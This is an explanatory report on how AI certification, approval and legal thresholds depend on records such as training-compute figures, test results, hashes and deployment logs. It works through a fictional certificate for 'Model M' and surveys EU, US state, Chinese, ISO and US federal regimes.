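# How AI certification and approval depend on compute records and deployment logs

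## What does it mean for an AI model to be certified or approved?

AI certification is a statement by an independent body that an AI model, an AI system or the organisation behind it meets a named standard. AI approval is permission to use a system for a stated purpose. A public authority or a committee inside the company that built the system can give that permission. Certification and approval are both statuses, meaning standings that an institution confers on a thing. Other statuses include "registered" and "above the legal threshold".

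Examining a model does not show whether it has been certified or approved. A model is a very large file of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers how much computing went into them, which tests the model passed or which copy customers are now using. Researchers can examine some of the inner workings of the most capable models, but their techniques cannot yet reliably verify those workings to another party, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Institutions therefore rely on records, and the developer, the company that trains the model, keeps most of them.

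The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define certification more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. In their *Conformity assessment* (2020), a company's own statement that its product meets the requirements is a "declaration". A statement is "certification" only if it comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control counts as part of the company. ISO and IEC add that a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself, so certifying a model does not automatically permit anyone to deploy it. Some authority has to attach that permission to the certificate.

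Many certificates in this field cover something other than a model. IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies that closed in January 2026, wrote in *What is certification?* (2021) that certification can cover products, processes, systems or persons. It said people most often associate certification with management systems, which are the procedures an organisation uses to run its work. Companies can have their AI management systems certified, and India's accreditation board, NABCB, checks the bodies that certify them using a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A company with such a certificate has satisfied an auditor about how it organises its AI work, but the certificate does not cover its models.

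### How an institution confers a status

The philosopher John Searle expressed the general idea as "X counts as Y in context C". Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, gives the example of a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall at first keeps people out physically. After it decays into a line of stones, the line keeps people out only because everyone accepts it as a boundary they may not cross. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* applies the formula to money, where a piece of paper from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). For an AI model, X might be a file that passed the tests in a particular standard, Y the status of certified model, and C the scheme of one certification body. The same file may have no status outside that scheme.

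A status brings rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. The owner of a house, for example, has rights over it and owes tax on it. Similarly, a developer with an approval is allowed to offer its model for the approved use, and may have duties to the approving authority, such as giving notice of any change.

One status can also be the basis for another. In Searle's example, making certain noises counts as uttering a sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, and the promise counts as entering into a contract. AI certification works similarly. A certain output counts as a correct answer, enough correct answers count as a pass, the pass counts as grounds for a certificate, and a health authority may let the certificate count as approval for use in clinics. Whoever decides at one level usually takes the level below as given, so an error in marking the answers can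 affect whether the model is approved for clinics.

An AI model can hold a certification it doesn't deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Ásta's account of "conferred" properties, using the example of a baseball umpire who confers on certain pitches the property of being a strike. Even if the umpire misjudges where the ball went, the pitch is a strike in the game. Similarly, a model whose certificate rests on a faulty test remains certified until the issuer suspends or withdraws the certificate.

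### Three ways a status can depend on a record

A record can be evidence that a model meets the conditions for a status such as certification. It can also be what gives the model that status, or it can trigger a duty. A false record causes different problems in each case.

A certification body uses test results as evidence of facts about a model that were true before anyone recorded them. For example, a laboratory might ask the model a thousand questions and write down the answers. If the results are false, the certificate gives false assurance and harms whoever relies on it. But another laboratory can still establish the facts by repeating the test, and the issuer can withdraw the certificate.

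A model becomes registered when a registrar enters it in an official register. The entry creates the status, and there is no separate fact of being registered. Searle's nearest parallel is the corporation, which is created by a kind of declaration under the laws of a state such as California, although no physical object is the corporation. Money can also exist without banknotes, as long as there is a system of recorded numbers that people can alter in each other's favour. Searle holds that the ledger entries still only represent the money, as the notation in blindfold chess represents the pieces, but he concedes that changing the entries can amount to paying and receiving. A mistaken or fraudulent entry in a register of models therefore gives a real status to the wrong model, or takes it from the right one, until somebody corrects the register. Testing the model again would not expose the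 error, so an investigator has to find out who had authority to make the entry, what application it was based on, and who has been able to change it since.

Some documents fall between being evidence of a status and creating it. Searle calls passports and marriage certificates "status indicators" because they show a status that exists apart from the paper. But he also cites the economist Hernando de Soto, who observed that in countries such as Egypt, many people hold land without a title deed. Their neighbours recognise them as owners, but they cannot use the land as security for a loan because the wider society demands official proof for that. Similarly, an AI certificate is only evidence of the certification body's decision, but a buyer may accept no other evidence.

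A record triggers a duty when, for instance, a law requires a developer to notify an authority once the computing used in training passes a threshold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar proposal, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing would check the notification before giving access to its chips. If a developer reports too low a figure, the authority does not open a review and the tests that would have followed never take place, so there is no certificate that a later test could show to be wrong. Reporting too high a figure mostly leads to unnecessary paperwork.

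The same record may serve more than one of these purposes. For example, a training compute figure can be evidence for a certificate and also determine whether a legal duty applies.

### The technical terms

A language model produces an answer by doing arithmetic with many stored numbers. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) calls the learned numbers inside a model its parameters. Model weights are a subset of the parameters (nearly all of them, in practice) and determine how strongly different inputs influence the output. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, the weights capture what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can reuse or modify the model. For most purposes, then, identifying a model means identifying its weights.

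A training run is the process that sets the weights. Software feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far its predictions are off, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips. At intervals the software saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. Developers usually pick one of the run's many checkpoints and train it further for particular purposes, a step called fine-tuning. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests, during which the weights normally stay fixed.

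Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. This total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers measure in FLOP per second.

A hash is a short, fixed-length code that a program computes from a file of any size. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a good hash function should make it infeasible to construct a file that yields a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different files with the same hash. Two people who compute the same hash can therefore be confident that they hold the same file. Another NIST definition says that changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Different hashes therefore don't show how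 much two files differ, and a copy of a model with one altered weight has a hash as unlike the original's as that of an unrelated model.

A digital signature ties a file or message to the holder of a secret key. The signer computes the signature with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's glossary page for *digital signature*, a valid signature gives assurance of who signed the data and that it has not changed since, but does not keep it confidential. A signature also does not show that the data is true, so a developer can sign a false compute figure and the signature will still pass every check.

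A log is a series of dated entries that software writes as it works. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for running models on users' own devices, describes what the entry for one answer could contain: the time to the millisecond, hashes of the question and answer, a hash identifying the model's weights, an identifier for the device, and details of the software, including the numerical precision at which the model ran. A hash links each entry to the next, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.

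ISO/IEC uses "attestation" for any formal statement that something meets its requirements. Computer engineers use it for a signed statement, often from hardware, of what software or model a machine was running. The rest of this report uses the engineers' meaning.

### The parts of a certificate, and Model M

ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, requires a certificate to identify at least the certification body, its client, the date, the scope, the expiry date if there is one, and the person who takes responsibility for it, normally by signing it. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must make the certification decision. The US Department of Agriculture reproduces these requirements in a checklist. *Scope of certification*, from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reprints the definition of "scope", which covers the product, the certification scheme,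 and the standard with its publication date, so that readers can tell which edition the product met.

This minimum does not include the evidence, which the certification body documents and keeps in its own confidential files. *BlockCert* (2025), a research method for extracting a language model's mechanisms block by block, provides an example of a certificate with its evidence attached. Each block has a machine-readable certificate that lists the model's name, the thresholds, the measured results, hashes of the files, and whether the block is certified under the stated policy. A small program then recomputes the hashes and measurements and checks that the verdict follows from them. This is possible because the weights are stored with the certificate. A company that sells access to a model but keeps the weights secret cannot offer the public the same check.

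A certificate's minimum contents also leave out conditions of use unless the scheme requires them. In aviation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate* rule includes operating limitations in the certificate for an aircraft design, along with the design itself. A useful certificate for an AI model also needs to state conditions of use, since a model that is safe for one task may be unsafe for another. It should also specify what is certified, the standard, the evidence, the issuer and the period of validity.

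In a fictional example, Company D has trained Model M and applied to Body B, an independent certification body, for a certificate under Standard S. A health authority accepts Body B's certificates as approval for the use stated on them.

| Part | Entry on Model M's certificate | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Model M, version 1.0; hash of the weights beginning 7c1e90ab | A hashing program on Company D's storage server; an engineer at Company D sent the result to Body B |
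| Standard | Standard S, 2026 edition | The organisation that publishes Standard S |
| Evidence: training compute | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Company D's scheduling and monitoring software, and an engineer who did the multiplication |
| Evidence: test results | 1,940 of 2,000 summaries free of serious error (pass mark 1,900); refusals of 988 out of 1,000 harmful requests (pass mark 980) | Body B's test program, Company D's server, and the people who marked the summaries |
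| Issuer | Body B, with its digital signature | The manager at Body B who controls the signing key |
| Period of validity | 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027 | Body B's decision under its own scheme |
| Conditions of use | One approved use: summarising patient letters for clinic staff, who check each summary; safety filter 2.3 switched on | Company D's application, and the reviewer at Body B who accepted it |

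The compute figure looks like a reading from an instrument, but it is the product of four numbers. Company D used 16,000 chips for 54 days, which is about 4.67 million seconds. Each chip can do at most 10^15 operations per second and on average did 40 per cent of that:

16,000 × 10^15 × 4.67 × 10^6 × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The number of chips and the dates come from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. The top speed comes from the chipmaker's data sheet, and the 40 per cent from monitoring software. An engineer then decided which jobs belonged to "the training of Model M" and multiplied the figures. If the engineer had entered 13 per cent instead of 40, the certificate would have looked just as precise, but the result would have been about 9.7 × 10^24, below a threshold of 10^25 instead of above it.

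Body B wrote the test, and its program sent the requests over the internet to a server that Company D runs. Body B saw the answers but not the machine, so it took Company D's word that the server was running the file whose hash is on the certificate.

People, not machines, produced the approved use. An employee of Company D described what the model was for, and a reviewer judged that the tests supported it. ISO/IEC distinguish two kinds of checking. Verification confirms that a claim about something that has already happened is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An auditor can in principle verify the compute figure but can only validate the approved use.

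Company D could tie more of this to the file than the certificate does. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list claims that a developer can sign and attach to a model by its hash. The training claims cover the data, the code, the software environment, the settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times of the run. The release claims include security scans, a summary of evaluations and the permissions the model needs. They propose an automatic gate that checks these claims before a model enters a company's trusted systems, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. This amounts to a small internal approval. The paper presents a design and has no measurements yet. Its list also omits the number of chips and their average utilisation, so nobody could use it to recompute Model M's 3.0 × 10^25.

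### Is the record true, complete and about this model?

An outsider can ask three things about any record: whether it is true, whether it is complete, and whether it is about the model in question. A record can do well on two of these and fail on the third.

A record is true if its entries match what happened. If Company D's monitoring software measured 40 per cent and the engineer typed 13, the record is false. Truth is hard to check because the person who knows the facts best often has a stake in them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that test results developers report about their own models provide "very little confidence" by themselves. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* calls logs on a company's servers "self-certifying", since the organisation that produces the log also controls the system that could modify it. The UN Scientific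 Advisory Board names four ways outsiders could avoid relying on a company's word: audits by people, software that leaves a hard-to-falsify trail, hardware that attests to what it did, and legal protection for employees who report what they know.

A record is complete if it leaves out nothing it should contain. Suppose Company D ran the refusal test five times on slightly different versions of its safety filter and kept only the run with 988 refusals. The recorded result would be true but misleading. Or suppose the engineer counted the 54-day run correctly but left out a month of earlier training from which the run started. An outsider can't find such omissions by inspecting only the remaining entries, and so needs some independent way to know what the record should contain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that certificates signed by chips about their own work should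 be comprehensive as well as authentic, so that an operator could not delete one or avoid creating it. A signature alone can't ensure this, because it protects only the entries that exist, but the paper proposes that secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with authorised software, may be able to.

Identity concerns whether the record describes the model the user has. A matching name is weak evidence that it does. Company D may have tested a checkpoint from early August, trained it for two more weeks, and sold the result as "Model M" too. The test results would then be true and complete, but they would describe a different set of weights. According to Tan and colleagues, training and release claims seldom have any cryptographic tie to the files they describe. Security certification for ordinary software is strict about identity. The CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified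 product changes?* explains that under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, the certificate for version 1.0 no longer applies to version 1.0.1. However, the original certificate can cover a changed version that has gone through a set maintenance process, which Common Criteria (2004) calls a "maintained" product.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests hashing an AI model's weights at the end of training, during the tests and in deployment, and comparing the results. Model M's certificate contains one hash, from Company D's storage server. It has none from the machine that answered Body B's 3,000 test requests or from the machines that now summarise patients' letters.

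## Which records do current laws and standards require, and when is a status lost?

The main AI regimes require descriptions of the system, event logs, risk assessments and accident reports. Under several regimes, nobody outside the company reads these records unless an authority asks. None of the main regimes expressly requires a company to prove, by comparing hashes, that its customers now use the same model an assessor tested.

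| Regime | Status | Main records | Who keeps them | Who checks them | How the status ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Conformity with the Act, shown by a CE mark; a certificate in some cases | Technical documentation, logs, declaration of conformity | The company selling the system; its customers also keep logs | The company itself in most categories, an outside body in some | The certificate expires, or its issuer suspends or withdraws it; the system leaves the market |
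| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model with systemic risk | Training compute figure, technical documentation | Developer | European Commission | The Commission accepts the developer's case against the classification |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer, with legal duties | Published safety framework, incident reports | Developer | State agencies | The company falls below the revenue threshold |
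| China, generative AI filing | Filed service, with a number | Security self-assessment, test questions, blocked keywords | Company offering the service | Cyberspace Administration | The company closes the service, or the regulator revokes the filing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certified management system | Policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits | Certified company | Certification body | Expiry, suspension or withdrawal |
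| US Executive Order 14409 | Covered frontier model | Classified results of cyber tests | US government | Director of the National Security Agency | The order gives no procedure |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest record-keeping duties for "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing, or because it is a safety component of a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. The duties fall mainly on the "provider", the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The system's provider may be a different company from the developer of the model inside it. If a hospital software firm built a letter-summarising tool on Model M, the firm would be the provider of the tool and Company D the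 provider of the model.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due to start. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply them. The postponement covers the classification of systems, the technical requirements and the duties of companies, but not the separate articles on certificates. Those articles have applied since August 2026, although there is in effect nothing to certify yet.

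Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit by the relevant date may keep selling others of the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. To rely on this exemption, a provider will presumably need records showing when it sold the first unit and that the design has not changed since.

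Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows which records providers will have to keep once the rules apply. Before a system goes on the market, its provider must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, then keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. For ten years after the launch, the provider must keep this documentation available to national authorities, along with its quality-management papers and any decisions by outside assessors.

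The minimum period for logs is much shorter. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on personal data, sets a different period. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. An investigator who opens a case in the third year of a system's life could therefore find a full description of the system but logs from only the last six months.

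The Act also leaves most of a log's contents to the provider. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks and "substantial modifications", or that help the provider and the deployer to monitor the system. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include the version of the model that made the match. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require logs to record version changes, though a provider could read "substantial modifications" as covering them.

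Osborne Clarke's text of Article 43 shows that providers will check seven of the eight categories of Annex III system themselves, through a procedure called internal control that involves no outside body. For the eighth category, biometrics, the provider may choose internal control only if it has applied EU-recognised standards or specifications in full. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority (the national regulator that monitors products on sale) acts as the notified body. Products in Annex I follow the procedure in their own sector's law, which may require an outside assessor.

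The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and adds the CE mark, whether it assessed the system itself through internal control or a notified body did. In ISO and IEC's terms, a system that went through internal control has a declaration but no certification. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE". The marks are otherwise the same, so buyers who don't know to look for the number may take every CE mark as evidence of an independent check.

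Most providers of Annex III systems must also register them in an EU database before launch. Providers that have concluded their Annex III system is not high-risk must register it too. The Digital Omnibus removed the requirement that these providers summarise their reasons in the entry, so the public loses that explanation, though national authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a notified body's certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. Technical documentation is one of the requirements, so a notified body could presumably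 withdraw a certificate over false documentation even if the system worked well.

A system that its own provider assessed has no certificate to lose. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. This duty depends on the provider acting against its own commercial interest, though a market surveillance authority can also intervene.

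A certificate can also lose its validity if the notified body that issued it loses its designation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36* sets out what happens then. The national authority identifies the affected certificates, reports within three months, and requires the body to suspend or withdraw any it issued unduly. The authority must also ensure that the body's files are kept, because they are needed to tell which certificates are sound. Sound certificates can stay valid for a time while another notified body takes over.

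### General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. A general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" counts as a model with systemic risk. Under Article 51, the law presumes such capabilities when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer counts these operations, and deciding how to count them is difficult.

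The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The notification must include information showing that the condition has been or will be met. Model M used 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP over 54 days, so at a steady pace it passed the threshold after about 18 days. But Company D could calculate the total before the run, so the two-week period probably began before training did.

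Osborne Clarke's text of Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk without the developer's figure, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A developer can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission rejects the argument if the evidence is insufficient. If the Commission designated the model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

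The classification imposes duties on the developer but is not an approval. The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model, and being on the Commission's list of systemic-risk models isn't evidence that the model is safe. The developer must also keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

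### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish what they do about severe risks and to report serious incidents. Complying with them does not mean that either state has approved or certified a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Model M is below this threshold but above the EU's. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million have the most extensive duties. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any material change, with the reasons, within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report with a summary of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe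 what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers, those with revenue over $500 million. Because New York is registering companies, a registration number would provide no information about any one model. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires outside audits.

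A company covered by both New York's and California's laws will need logs good enough to describe an incident within three days. But in both states, the reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident. A company with poor logs may never learn that someone misused its model, and so may have nothing to report. Closer monitoring will probably lead a company to report more incidents and look worse.

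In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. The company side is already working, since disclosure only requires publishing online. Verification requires people who can test claims about frontier models, and the report concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

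### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring approval before launch. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company offering it must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The procedure is formally a filing but in practice works much like a licence. The CAC's provincial office examines the papers and may test the service before passing the case to the national office, and companies generally wait for a filing number before opening the service to the public.

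The filing is based on a security self-assessment, which the company submits with supporting papers such as its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), the technical document behind the early filings, set a minimum of 2,000 questions for the test bank. At least 90 per cent of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

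This resembles the test that Body B gave Model M, except that the company runs it and writes up the result. The questions are also mostly about content, including political material, discrimination and infringement of others' rights. A filing number is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. A company that builds its service on another company's filed model can usually complete a simpler local registration, which relies on the earlier filing.

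### ISO/IEC 42001 and the word "certified"

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. An auditor checks whether the company has an AI policy, assesses risks, considers the effects of its systems on people, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The auditor relies on the company's own paperwork, interviews and samples of its work. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

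Such a certificate covers a company's procedures for managing AI, but buyers often read it as a judgement on the product, partly because the standard has "artificial intelligence" in its title and certified companies put the badge on the web page where they sell their models. An auditor may also open the impact assessment for Model M to check whether Company D wrote one and followed its own procedure. A buyer who hears that the auditor "reviewed the Model M file" could reasonably assume that the auditor judged the model, but the auditor need not run it or check whether its summaries are accurate. The certificate would remain valid even if Company D replaced Model M with a much worse model, as long as it followed its procedures while doing so.

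ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars clients from using the certification mark on a product or in any way that suggests the product conforms. A company may therefore say "Company D's AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" but not "Model M is ISO 42001 certified." A buyer should also read the scope on the certificate, because certification can cover one department and exclude the one that trains the company's models.

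The certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act either. Under Article 40, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only if the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. An international standard does not qualify without that publication.

### The US federal government

No general federal rule requires a developer to obtain approval for an AI model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The current policy is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its provisions cannot be used to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The White House accord that AI companies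 signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

However, the order does create a status called "covered frontier model". It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the threshold above which a model receives this status. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners.

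This regime relies less on the developer's paperwork than the others in the table because government staff can test the model's capabilities themselves. But developers give access voluntarily, and outsiders can't check the government's conclusions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It adds that the order gives no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, because their contracts restrict outside work and they don't depend on money from developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a published cyber benchmark could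 guide attackers and let developers train their models to a particular result. Those reasons don't apply to the criteria for trusted partners, which the federation wants the standards agency NIST to publish.

### When records are missing, late or false

In the EU, missing and false records carry different maximum fines. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities misleading information. For large companies, the higher figure in each pair applies. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face up to €300 million for failing to keep proper documentation and up to €100 million for misleading an authority about it. An authority might impose both fines, but the lower maximum for misleading it does little to deter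 a company that expects to avoid detection. Developers of general-purpose models face up to 3 per cent or €15 million for either breach.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office more ways to obtain records. The new powers cover most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy data, seal records and order a company to retain everything relevant to compliance. It can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for late answers to a binding request. If it closed a case because the company made commitments, it can reopen the case when it finds that the company's information was wrong or incomplete.

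The AI Office has five years from an infringement to act on it, but a company may lawfully delete most logs after six months. The main evidence of an incident in a system's first year could therefore be gone well before the time limit expires, and an order to retain data cannot recover logs that have already been deleted.

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including missing a reporting deadline or failing to publish a required document. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Penalties for repeated violations could add up,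 but neither state issues an approval that it could revoke, and the model stays on sale while the case proceeds.

China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which its generative AI rules use for filings, let the regulator revoke a filing that a company obtained with false materials and issue a public warning. The regulator also doesn't accept incomplete applications. Fines under the provisions are capped at 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), so the main threat to a company is losing access to the market.

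If a certified company refuses a surveillance audit, or its management system persistently fails to meet the requirements, an ISO/IEC 42001 certification body suspends the certificate, normally for no more than six months. If the company still hasn't solved the problem, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope, but it cannot impose a fine. Executive Order 14409 has no penalty for a developer that withholds a model, because developers are free to do so.

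### Whether the public can see a withdrawal

In the EU, Article 45 requires a notified body that withdraws a certificate to inform the other notified bodies and the authority that oversees it, but doesn't mention the public. An outsider would have to check the EU database, where an entry includes the system's status and the expiry date of any certificate. But the provider is responsible for entering and updating that information, so a withdrawn certificate could still look valid until the provider updates the entry. Systems for policing, migration and border control are registered in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and their entries omit certificate details. The AI Office, by contrast, must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the company's name and any penalty.

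Californians can read a developer's framework and see when it changes, but the state's public records law doesn't cover incident reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary of these reports. In China, the regulator publishes lists of filed services, and each service has to display its filing information. The lists mainly cover new filings, so they are more reliable for checking who obtained a filing number than who still has one. Models designated under Executive Order 14409 may never appear on a public list.

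The certification body that issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must tell anyone who asks whether the certificate is still valid. A buyer who relies on the copy on Company D's website would not learn of a suspension, because the document and its expiry date would stay the same.

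## How well can a training-compute figure decide a model's legal status?

A high training-compute figure is a good reason to examine a model, but models with low figures may need examining too. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. The figure also depends on which computing the developer counts, and outsiders cannot calculate it reliably without the developer's records.

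### Two ways to count

A developer can calculate training compute from the hardware or from the model. The compute figure on Model M's certificate came from the hardware method: chips × peak speed × seconds × utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reached on average. Suppose Company D now trains version 2.0 of Model M on 20,000 chips of the same kind for 60 days (5.18 million seconds), again at 40 per cent utilisation:

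20,000 × 10^15 × 5.18 × 10^6 × 0.40 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The second method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training text, and the result by six. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If Model M 2.0 has 400 billion parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens, the answer is nearly the same:

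6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Both methods are easy to get wrong. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so the formula needs the active parameters instead of the total. If Model M 2.0 had eight times as many total parameters as active ones, using the total would give 3.3 × 10^26. In the hardware method, the usual mistake is using the wrong peak speed. Many chips run at least twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an engineer who takes the wrong line from the data sheet will get a result that is too high or too low by a factor of two or more.

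*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both figures, because a large gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false entry. A small gap can have an innocent cause. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later, and an engineer may or may not count the repeated work. Matching figures can still be false, because the developer supplies the inputs to both formulas. If Company D understated the utilisation and the number of tokens by the same proportion, the two totals would still agree.

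### What goes into the total

The figure of 4.1 × 10^25 operations covers only pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Suppose Company D then uses 4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It also uses 2 × 10^25 operations for synthetic data, which is training text that another model generates.

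| What Company D counts | Total FLOP | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 8.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

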